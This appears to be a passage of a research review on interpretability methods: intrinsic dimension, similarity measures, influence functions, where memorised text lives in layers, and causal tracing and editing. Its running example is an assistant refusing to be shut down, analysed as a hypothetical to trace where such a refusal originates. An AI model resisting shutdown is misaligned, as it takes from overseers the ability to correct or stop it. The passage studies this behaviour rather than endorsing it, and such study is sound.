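The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe it locally. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but two numbers fix any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Researchers can estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points, because the higher the dimension, the less a neighbourhood has to widen to take in twice as many points. It must be 1.41 times as wide in two dimensions, but only 1.07 times as wide in ten.

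*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations at each layer of five 32-layer models. The activations had 4,096 entries, but their intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. It rose to a peak that usually began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. Shuffling the words in the text greatly reduced the peak, and untrained models had none.

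The authors interpret this peak as a phase of abstraction. Probes for grammar and coherence reached about their best accuracy within it, while probes for sentence length and particular words got worse. The word probes tended to recover in later layers, as expected if the upper layers prepare specific tokens. This is the closest match in the similarity literature to the pattern Grosse and colleagues reported in 2023, with words in the lowest and highest layers and themes in between, although the peak starts in what they would call the lower third.

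Not every model fits this pattern. OPT-6.7B peaked late, at about layers 17 to 23, and OLMo-7B had a second peak near the end as high as the first. A high intrinsic dimension also doesn't show what the extra coordinates encode. That part of the interpretation depends on the probes, which have the weaknesses of any probe.

The same peak helps predict which layers resemble brain activity. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* fitted linear maps from the layers of six language models and three speech models to the brain responses of people listening to podcasts. Across all the models, a layer's intrinsic dimension correlated at 0.72 with how well the layer predicted functional MRI scans, and at 0.43 with how well it predicted recordings from electrodes on the brain. For the language models alone, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.83. The most predictive layer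 was always within five layers of the peak.

The speech model WavLM-base-plus was the clearest exception, with a correlation of −0.14 for the scans. This was apparently because it matched the brain's processing of sound more than its processing of meaning. In Pythia-160m, the correlation of 0.33 was not statistically significant.

High intrinsic dimension is probably a result of rich features rather than the reason layers match the scans. Random features had a higher intrinsic dimension than the best model layers but predicted the scans poorly, with a correlation of about 0.04, compared with over 0.1 for those layers.

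*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies and also finds that middle layers usually predict brain activity best. The best depth again varied, with LLaMA models peaking relatively early and OPT models about three-quarters of the way through. These results are evidence that middle layers don't stand out merely because of the probe or similarity score used. They are weaker evidence that middle layers represent themes, because a brain's response to a story also reflects the meanings of single words, and a layer could predict that part well without representing what the story is about.

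### What can distort a similarity score

A few directions with a lot of variance can dominate CKA. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) shows why by writing the score in terms of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

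Here $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the variances of the components at the two layers, and $\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2$ measures how similarly two components order the inputs. Suppose two layers share one component with 90 per cent of the variance and have nothing in common in the other 10 per cent. If that remainder is a single component at each layer, CKA is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, so the difference between the layers barely affects it.

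Similarity measures can miss a large loss of information. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. The change measured by CKA exceeded the usual difference between two training runs only after 97 per cent of the components had been deleted. By then a probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

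Variance is also a bad guide to what a model uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. Under RSA, this network looked very similar to one trained on the easy property alone and very different from one trained on the hard property alone. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), show that adding three or four easy properties can push the hard one down to the fifth or sixth component.

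This is a serious problem for the shutdown example. Passages about robots are probably common in training text and easy to detect, but it may be harder to work out whether complying would end the assistant's own operation. The robot topic could therefore shape the whole similarity table even if the answer depended on whether the assistant would be shut down.

Token frequency can also interfere with comparisons in the lower layers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier evidence that rare words occupy a distinct region of BERT's embedding space and distort similarity scores. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) found that the link between a token's frequency and how unusual its activations looked was strongest in the lower layers and weakened in higher ones. Two texts full of different rare words might therefore look alike in the lower layers. Because this effect would fade with depth,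 an apparent shift from similarity in wording to similarity in meaning could partly reflect the weakening influence of frequency.

Similarity scores can even be high by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level of CKA rises with the width of the vectors relative to the number of inputs. For two unrelated sets of 2,000 random vectors with 4,096 independent entries each, it would be about 0.67. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so their chance level should be lower. Picking the best match among many pairs of layers raises scores further, and deeper models have more pairs.

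They correct for this by shuffling which input goes with which, recomputing the score many times, and counting only what exceeds the shuffled scores. This correction removed most of the apparent convergence between different models on global measures such as CKA, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

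The paraphrase and translation results hold up fairly well against this objection because most of them use neighbour-based measures. The choice of measure also doesn't always matter much. When *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) replaced RSA with CKA, scores shifted between brain regions but still correlated at 0.91 with the originals. It mattered more for Cheng and colleagues, who got no interpretable result from RSA on language model layers but found that CKA broadly agreed with their neighbour-based measure.

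Even with better statistics, two layers may score alike while doing different things. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* that a layer can rotate its main directions, reshuffle nearest neighbours or move closer to the final layer's arrangement, and that these changes can produce similar overall scores. In their 31 models, the path of the main directions through the layers bent most sharply at a relative depth of 0.56 in encoder-based embedding models, which represent whole texts as vectors, but at 0.78 in ordinary base language models. A "middle layer" result from one architecture may therefore not apply to another.

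### Why agreement with influence counts for less than it seems

Similarity studies and layerwise influence are not independent evidence, because both depend on input similarity. Leaving the curvature correction aside, influence between two tokens at a layer is input similarity times error similarity. CKA uses the same kind of input similarity, and RSA uses much the same information, because the squared distance between two input vectors $a$ and $a'$ is $\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert a'\rVert^2-2\,a\cdot a'$. Similarity studies usually use the running vector after a layer and often average it over a sentence, whereas influence uses the inputs to the MLP's weight matrices, token by token. But the first of those inputs is normally a rescaled copy of the running vector, so the vectors used by the two methods are closely related.

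Suppose that, in a middle layer, the input activations for the assistant's refusal have a similarity of 0.7 with those for a robot story and 0.2 with those for a medical consent form. If the error similarity is 0.5 for both texts, multiplying the two similarities gives influences of 0.35 and 0.10. The story ranks first only because its activations are more similar. If a researcher ran RSA on the same layer and found robot texts grouped together, she would be measuring the same activation similarity again.

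The curvature correction weakens this link. CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, while the correction reduces the weight of directions that are common across the training data. A broad feature such as "this is a dialogue" could therefore dominate a CKA score but count for much less in an influence score. Agreement between the two would be some evidence for a shared result, particularly on the same model and texts, but weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods.

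Similarity studies can't measure the error signals. These may matter a lot, since Schoenegger and Roth found low agreement between attribution methods based on gradients and methods based on a model's internal states, at least over random documents.

A fairer test would compare texts whose activations at a middle layer are equally similar to the query's, with only half of the texts sharing its theme. If the thematic texts still had more influence through that layer, the error signals would carry information about theme that RSA and CKA had not measured. If the difference disappeared, the layer-restricted rankings would mostly reflect activation similarity.

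## Is memorised text stored in particular layers?

Studies disagree about which layers store memorised text. Some point to the lowest layers and others to the highest, and several conclude that it is spread over much of the network. If influence through the lower and upper layers is a sign of copying, passages that a model has certainly memorised should stand out in those layers whichever model and method researchers use, but they don't do so consistently.

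### Following memorised passages through training

The most detailed evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training data and many intermediate checkpoints. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, calculated how much each part of a training step changes the loss on a given passage $x$. If $\theta_s$ are the weights before step $s$, then

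$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x)-\ell(\theta_s;x)=-\sum_\rho \Phi_s(x)\cdot u_s^\rho.$$

Each $u_s^\rho$ is one component of the step, such as the contribution of a single training sequence, momentum from earlier steps, or weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly. $\Phi_s(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones.

This averaging makes the decomposition exact. Suppose the loss is $w^2$ and a step moves $w$ from 1 to 0. The gradient at the start is 2, which would predict a fall of 2, but the average gradient over the step is 1, which gives the true fall of 1.

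Each term in the sum is a product of three factors:

$$-\lVert\Phi_s(x)\rVert\;\lVert u_s^\rho\rVert\;\cos(\Phi_s(x),u_s^\rho)$$

The change in loss on a passage is the product of three factors. Sensitivity is how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights, size is how large the update is, and alignment is how far the update points in the direction that would improve prediction of the passage. With a sensitivity of 2, an update of size 0.01 and an alignment of 0.3, the loss falls by 0.006. With an alignment of −0.3, it rises by the same amount, and the model forgets a little. The total change in loss can also be split by layer, as influence scores can, but here it includes attention and the embeddings.

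The public checkpoints lack the optimiser's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each checkpoint. They inserted their passages into a batch of other training text, left out momentum and estimated how the optimiser would have scaled the step. The decomposition is therefore exact only for these simulated steps, not for the original training.

The researchers chose four groups of 32 sequences. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The memorised sequences were either "recited", if they occurred more than five times in the training data, or "recollected", if they occurred at most five times. The other two groups were controls that the model had not memorised, split by frequency in the same way. The researchers filtered out code and repetitive text because a model can often complete these without having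 memorised them.

In the one-billion-parameter model, the alignment between a passage and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, around 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for both control groups. These values are below 1 largely because the optimiser rescales the step for each weight. The two kinds of memorised text differed more in how training on other data affected them. Updates from other text had increasingly negative alignment with the recited sequences, while their alignment with the recollected ones stayed near zero. This may explain why some passages need many repetitions, since the model keeps partly forgetting them and has to learn them again.

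Memorised passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, and their alignment with their own updates was also highest there. Forgetting of recited text was concentrated in layers 0 to 3 of 16. These were peaks in a broad distribution, and Eichin and colleagues describe memorisation as spread across the model. The results fit the claim about the lower layers, but the top layers showed no matching peak.

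They then ranked individual weights by how much they had helped to lower the loss on the memorised passages, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. Embedding weights dominated the ranking at first, but zeroing them damaged predictions on the control texts as quickly as it removed the memorised passages. Eichin and colleagues concluded that the large updates to the embeddings were a by-product of training and not part of the memory. Once they excluded the embeddings, zeroing about one weight in 50,000 stopped the verbatim recall and changed the loss on the control texts by less than 0.1.

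Most of these weights were in the attention layers, even though alignment had been highest in the MLPs. So in this study, intervening was most effective in a different component from the one where training on a passage acted most strongly.

In models of up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head in the first layer removed nearly all the recall. The billion-parameter model could still recall only 5 recited sequences and 1 recollected sequence. Some of this effect may be general damage, because the control loss also rose by about 0.25, which means the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by about 22 per cent. A 32-token exact match is easy to break, since a model left with 95 per cent accuracy on each token would complete only about 19 per cent of the passages. No single head had the same effect in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

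### Evidence for other layers

An earlier study also found a lower-layer pattern. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, compared 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M had memorised with others from its training data. The memorised paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, as one would expect of text the model already predicts well, but more of their gradient was in the lower layers. (One figure caption in the paper describes the opposite pattern, but the abstract and main text agree on this one.)

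One attention head in layer 1 attended mainly to rare, distinctive tokens, and changing one such token could disrupt a whole recitation. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" with a random token cut the match from 50 tokens to 5, although the word came about 20 tokens before the part the model had to produce. Stoehr and colleagues also made the model unlearn memorised paragraphs by training only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients, but training a random 0.1 per cent did not work.

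Other results point to the upper layers. In the influence study by Grosse and colleagues, influence on famous quotations tended towards these layers. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, reached a similar conclusion by disabling attention in one layer at a time in GPT-Neo and Pythia models. They made each position attend only to itself, so the layer could no longer bring in information from earlier words.

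Bypassing attention in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B sharply reduced recitation and barely affected scores on standard benchmarks. The effect was weaker in larger models. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation.

Disabling attention in the early layers also stopped nearly all recitation, but it reduced the model's benchmark performance to chance as well. Recitation therefore needs attention in both the early and upper layers, whereas benchmark performance was mostly preserved without attention in the upper layers. Part of this difference may come from the tests, because a small disturbance near the output can change one word and spoil an exact match without changing which multiple-choice answer the model selects.

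### Why the studies disagree

Eichin and colleagues and Menta and colleagues both studied Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and both counted text as memorised if the model reproduced a 32-token continuation exactly. The choice of model and the definition of memorisation therefore can't explain why one group emphasises the lower layers and the other the upper ones. The choice of measure explains much of the difference, since gradients and interventions show different things about a layer.

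Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, measured next-token probabilities at every layer of 20 models in six families. The probability of the token a model produced rose sharply in the later layers whether or not the model had memorised the text. Memorised tokens reached higher probabilities, but the sharp rise seems to be part of how models generate any text.

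The layers involved also depend on the type of passage. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, divided memorised sequences into those a model can largely guess from the opening, for example because they repeat a phrase or follow a template, and those it has to recall. They trained image classifiers on maps of the model's attention to distinguish guessable, recalled and unmemorised text. For Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, the attention patterns that identified guessable text were strongest in the lower layers and peaked at layer 6. For recalled text, they were strongest near the top and peaked in the last layer. The intermediate layers mattered most for identifying unmemorised text.

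Dentan and colleagues also found that 54 per cent of the samples in the GPT-Neo study were code, which is easier to guess because its syntax is strict. This plausibly explains the lower-layer result of Stoehr and colleagues, but not the Pythia result, because Eichin and colleagues had removed code and repetitive text and still found a concentration in the lower layers. The classifiers used only attention patterns and left out the MLPs, and the patterns that distinguish the groups may not be the ones that produce the text.

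The two studies also differ on memorised text that occurs only a few times in the training data. Dentan and colleagues found no distinct attention pattern for it, and suspect that much of it has near-copies elsewhere or follows a template. Eichin and colleagues found that models are less prone to forget it. Near-copies could explain this by reinforcing the memorised text during training, so the two findings may be compatible.

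Differences between models explain some of the remaining variation. Chen and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head with the average of the other heads in its layer, then measured how much of a memorised sequence the model still produced. Important heads were spread across the layers in a similar way within a model family (close to 0.9 on their similarity score for Pythia), but differently between families. In Pythia-12B, the number of heads that mattered for many kinds of text peaked in the early-middle layers and then fell steadily. OLMo2-13B had a similar peak but also had a good number of these heads in later layers.

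The families also memorise different kinds of text. Code and other highly structured text made up 74 per cent of what Pythia-12B had memorised, compared with 44 per cent for OLMo3-32B. An apparent difference in depth between the models could therefore come from the mixture of text sampled. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, found similar variation when they applied four localisation methods to 12 language classification tasks. Memorisation happened gradually over the layers, in a way that depended on the task.

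One reason studies point to different layers may be that recitation has several stages. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) offers evidence from GPT-Neo 125M that some components trigger a recitation and others keep it going. If these components are at different depths, two studies could each correctly locate part of the mechanism, but in different layers.

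Any one component may also have many substitutes. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, looked for attention heads that GPT-2 XL could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Removing 729 of its 1,200 heads cut the number of memorised sequences it could complete from 5,540 to 473 and slightly improved its predictions on held-out Wikipedia text. Choosing heads with a different benchmark gave a different set, and removing that set also greatly reduced recitation. Removing 729 heads at random reduced recitation even more, but it ruined the model. These results make it unlikely that memorised text is stored in a single place, at least in attention.

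### Memorising with the machinery of generalisation

The claim about outer layers holds only if copying and abstraction are separate enough to happen in different layers. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested how the two are related. They trained small transformers on problems with clear rules but gave a few of the training examples wrong answers, which a model can learn only by memorising them.

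One task was adding two four-digit numbers. Early in training, the model gave the right answer even for the sums whose training answers were wrong. It later memorised the wrong answers but kept calculating the right ones. Du and colleagues read off the first digit of the answer at each of the model's four layers. At the third layer, the correct digit ranked first for about half of these sums, and the memorised digit ranked first for about 10 per cent, roughly the rate expected from guessing. At the last layer, the memorised digit ranked first for nearly all of them.

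The second task had questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer by reasoning, the model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recall whom Drew has a crush on. It shouldn't need Drew to recite a memorised wrong answer. But when the researchers removed the information about the intermediate person from the activations, the model became much worse at producing memorised answers too, though its performance fell less than on ordinary questions.

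Du and colleagues also traced circuits, the sets of connections between components that a model needs for a task. The circuits for applying the general rule appeared to be subsets of those for producing memorised exceptions. These models memorised exceptions by adding to the general mechanism, mostly in later layers, rather than bypassing it.

The wrong answers appeared late, which is some support for a link between upper layers and memorised text. But recall also depended on intermediate results from lower layers, so influence through the middle layers doesn't rule out memorisation. The models were also tiny and the tasks artificial. A memorised exception has to override a rule, whereas a line from a novel doesn't contradict the rules of English, so a model might recite it in a rather different way.

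Experiments on an artificial grammar also suggest that there is no sharp boundary. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, used sequences of six words drawn from 60. Encoding a sequence takes 35.4 bits for a model that has learned nothing, and 20.9 bits for one that has learned the grammar perfectly but not which sequences were in the training data. If a training sequence takes fewer than 20.9 bits, the model must have stored something about that particular sequence. Early in training, the number of bits fell towards 20.9 for both training and new sequences. Later, and only in the larger models, it fell further for training sequences and rose for new ones.

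This measure separates memorisation from generalisation without looking at layers, but it needs a known grammar, which natural language doesn't have. The order isn't universal either. Eichin and colleagues found that Pythia did much of its memorising while it was still learning basic grammar.

### Separating them by curvature

Another approach looks for the distinction within each layer, in the curvature of the loss. The loss for a single memorised passage tends to be sharply curved, because a small change to the right weights disrupts the model's recitation. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that averaging over many texts reverses this pattern.

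Suppose each of 1,000 memorised passages depends on its own direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. Averaged over all the passages, each direction's curvature is only 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of just 1 for each, has an average curvature of 1. Shared mechanisms should therefore have higher average curvature than weights that serve only a few texts.

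Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature with K-FAC, which is closely related to the method behind the 2023 influence scores. They split the MLP weights in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer model, into components and removed those with the lowest curvature. This edit reduced the share of a set of memorised passages that the model completed exactly from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. For historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to develop the edit, the share fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. Allowing up to a quarter of the tokens to be wrong raised these results only to 8.8 and 23.8 per cent, so most failures involved more than a few wrong words.

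Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The table shows a gradual range from recitation to logic, with facts and arithmetic in between. The edit also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a fifth on ordinary text.

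These results are the best support here for a link between outer layers and memorisation. The three edited layers are in the upper third of the model, and in image classifiers the same edit worked best in the first and last layers. But Merullo and colleagues chose the layers by trying out edits on memorised text. The edited layers also contained components that general abilities relied on, and curvature distinguished these from the components that mattered most for recitation.

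The 2023 influence scores divide by curvature, so they give extra weight to low-curvature directions, up to a limit set by the damping. Some of the influence through a middle layer could therefore pass through directions used mainly to recite particular texts. Researchers could check this by splitting each layer's influence into high- and low-curvature parts.

Curvature doesn't distinguish memorisation in every layer. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) made a small image classifier memorise 500 images of random noise. When they kept only the high-curvature directions in the first layer, the classifier retained nearly all of its accuracy on real images, but its accuracy on the noise stayed below 30 per cent. The same procedure in the last layer couldn't separate the two kinds of accuracy.

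They also trained classifiers on images with some wrong labels. In one late layer, the separation was clear when they computed curvature from correctly labelled images and much weaker when they included the mislabelled ones. Nobody has a comparably clean sample of the text that a large language model learns from.

Curvature may also be unreliable for judging individual cases. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies image generators, presents average curvature as a good indicator of how much a model memorises overall, but a poor indicator of how often it copies a particular image.

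### What depth can say about a single answer

Suppose training data influenced the assistant's refusal to be shut down mostly through the lower and upper layers. A researcher would then have reason to search the training data for the refusal's sentences, but not enough evidence to call it a quotation. To interpret the result, they would need the same influence scores for passages the model has certainly memorised and for passages it hasn't, matched for length and type of text. Because important heads are distributed so similarly within a model family, a comparison made on one model might apply to other models in that family, but probably not to those in another.

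It is simpler to run the usual completion test for verbatim memorisation, with unseen text as a comparison. Internal measurements can also help, even if they don't distinguish between layers. Eichin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each sequence's loss, sensitivity, update size and alignment, all computed for the whole network. Using a checkpoint less than a third of the way through training, the classifier predicted which sequences the finished model would have memorised with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

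## Does locating a behaviour in a layer show what produces it?

Unlike influence scores, probes and similarity measures, a causal intervention changes something inside the model while it produces an answer, to see whether the answer changes too. The best-known version for facts is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

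### Breaking an answer and repairing it

Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL should continue with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually destroys the answer.
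3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The effect of that activation is the amount of probability it brings back:

$$\text{indirect effect}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.92 in the clean run, almost zero in the corrupted run and 0.40 after the restoration. Restoring the activation recovers about 43 per cent of the lost probability.

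Activation patching, the general technique, doesn't need noise. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) replaces Michael Jordan with Pelé in a prompt, which changes the answer from basketball to soccer, and then restores activations from the Jordan prompt. This keeps the input natural, whereas noisy embeddings are unlike anything the model saw in training.

Across 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found that noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the running vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered an average of 8.7 of those points. Restoring it in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

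The running vector contains everything that earlier layers have added, so this result doesn't show that layer 15 itself produced the effect. The researchers therefore restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They then froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state and repeated the test. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. The MLPs in between seem to turn a representation of the subject into facts about it. Meng and colleagues propose that attention in higher layers then copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

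They call these the middle layers, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so layer 15 is on the border between the lower and middle thirds. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found the same two sites in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and described the one at the subject as "early-to-mid-layer". The method can't locate a fact very precisely, because a single MLP contributes so little that researchers usually restore several adjacent ones together. Park and Jo restored ten at a time in models with 32 and 28 layers, so each window covered about a third of the network.

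### Why influence on facts can lie higher

For the simple factual queries that Grosse and colleagues studied, influence leaned towards the upper layers rather than the site that causal tracing found. Both findings can be true because causal tracing shows which activations carry information about the subject while the model answers, whereas influence concerns changes to the weights.

Given the prompt "Water is composed of", an MLP in a fairly low layer might respond to "Water" by adding information about hydrogen and oxygen to the running vector. Noise on "Water" would prevent this, so tracing would point to that MLP. But if the model already encodes the chemistry, more training on a textbook might mainly raise the probability of the word "hydrogen", largely by changing the upper layers.

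The strong effect near the output in causal tracing fits this account only loosely, because attention dominates that effect and the influence scores cover only MLPs. The scores also add up contributions from every token position, whereas tracing measures each position separately. If the account is right, influence at the last subject token should be in lower layers than influence at the end of the prompt. Splitting the scores by position as well as by layer would test this.

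### Editing a fact where tracing doesn't find it

Meng and colleagues also checked their account by changing weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix in an MLP as a memory that maps keys to values:

$$Wk=v$$

The key $k$ is the activation that represents the subject at its last token, and the value $v$ is what the MLP adds in response. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME searches for a value that makes it answer "Paris". It then changes $W$ so that the old key produces the new value, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. Meng and colleagues found that such edits also worked on paraphrases of the prompt and mostly didn't affect answers about other subjects. This is better evidence of abstraction than a peak in tracing, because the new association isn't tied to one wording.

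It also seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that inference one fact at a time. They measured the tracing effect at each layer for 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. Then they used ROME to replace each true answer with a false one, editing at nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible rise in the false answer's probability that it achieved.

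The tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. Its correlation with the edit score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, and close to zero at most layers. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in layers 4 to 9 still changed them. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

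The last figure is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the final one, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Tracing explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation even when they trained the model to give the true answer despite a noisy subject, the variant designed to resemble tracing most closely.

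Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. On this account, finding where a model stores a fact doesn't show where best to edit it. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They tested only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and they warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

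### How much a successful edit proves

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the argument from facts to a behaviour, truthfulness. They used a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads and selected the 16 heads where probes best distinguished true answers from false ones. A standard edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would count this as good evidence that the behaviour is located in the selected heads.

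But the standard edit was built from the same activation statistics used to choose the heads. When Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, editing random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across the model. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If an assistant stopped refusing shutdown after an edit to one layer, that would show that the layer can control the refusal, but not that the refusal normally comes from there.

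Later work on facts partly supports a link between tracing and editing. Park and Jo also studied two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They compared the average tracing effect at each layer with the success of edits there. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well above the layers identified by tracing. LLaDA's high correlation is based on averages over many facts, so it doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing predicts which facts a given layer can edit. In both models, removing MLP outputs gave nearly the same location as restoring them, so the tracing result doesn't seem to be an artefact of one technique.

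Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that editing one fixed layer per model works almost as well as editing the best layer for each fact. On one of the harder datasets, GPT-2 XL scored 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with the best fixed layer and 0.69 with the layer chosen by tracing. The location of the good layers varied between models. To find them with little compute, Datta and colleagues multiply a layer's gradient for the old fact by its gradient for the new one, which amounts to layerwise influence without the curvature correction. Layers chosen this way usually gave somewhat better edits than layers chosen by tracing, which makes sense because influence and editing both concern changes to weights. For the same reason, agreement between influence and the best place to edit would be weak evidence of which layers normally produce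 an answer.

Causal tracing doesn't always locate more abstract material in the middle layers either. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced mathematical and physical rules expressed as formulas, descriptions in words and worked numerical examples. In GPT-J, the effects peaked at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and at layers 13 to 15 for worked examples, and three other models showed the same order. General statements of a rule therefore depended on lower layers than its application to particular numbers. This may be because a worked example requires a calculation, while a formula can be recalled whole.

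Wang and colleagues then edited each rule's formula and description in the early layers and its worked examples in the middle layers. Their method scored about 50 percentage points higher than the best existing one on whether an edited rule was consistent across these three forms. Tracing did help with editing here, though part of the gain may come from making two separate updates rather than from choosing the right layers.

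Fine-tuning can also change which layer tracing identifies. *Moir* (2026) reports that the tracing peak for facts in Qwen3 shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. Locations found in a pretrained model, like those in the 2023 influence study, may not hold for the assistant built from it.

### What the second half of the layers contributes

Upper-layer influence is easier to interpret if we know something about what the upper layers do. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school-level maths problems for most of the experiments. The researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later contributions substantially. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although the second-half layers mattered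 about as much for the next-token probabilities.

A second version of the experiment skipped a layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. So these layers don't seem to compute intermediate results that the model uses later in the text.

The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts the running vector at each layer directly into next-token probabilities. From about the middle of the network, the five most likely tokens increasingly matched those of the final prediction, so the second half appears to adjust a prediction that has already begun to form.

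This gives a reason to expect surface overlap in the upper layers whether or not a model is copying. If those layers only determine the wording of the assistant's refusal, a medical consent form could strongly influence the refusal through them without affecting the decision to refuse. A memorised answer would have to pass through the same layers, so the depth profile alone can't show whether the model is copying.

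The middle third used for influence scores spans both halves. In an 80-layer model like this one, it runs from about layer 27 to layer 53, so roughly half of it lies in the part of the network that mostly refines predictions. If the pattern holds for other models, "middle-layer influence" combines influence from two rather different stages.

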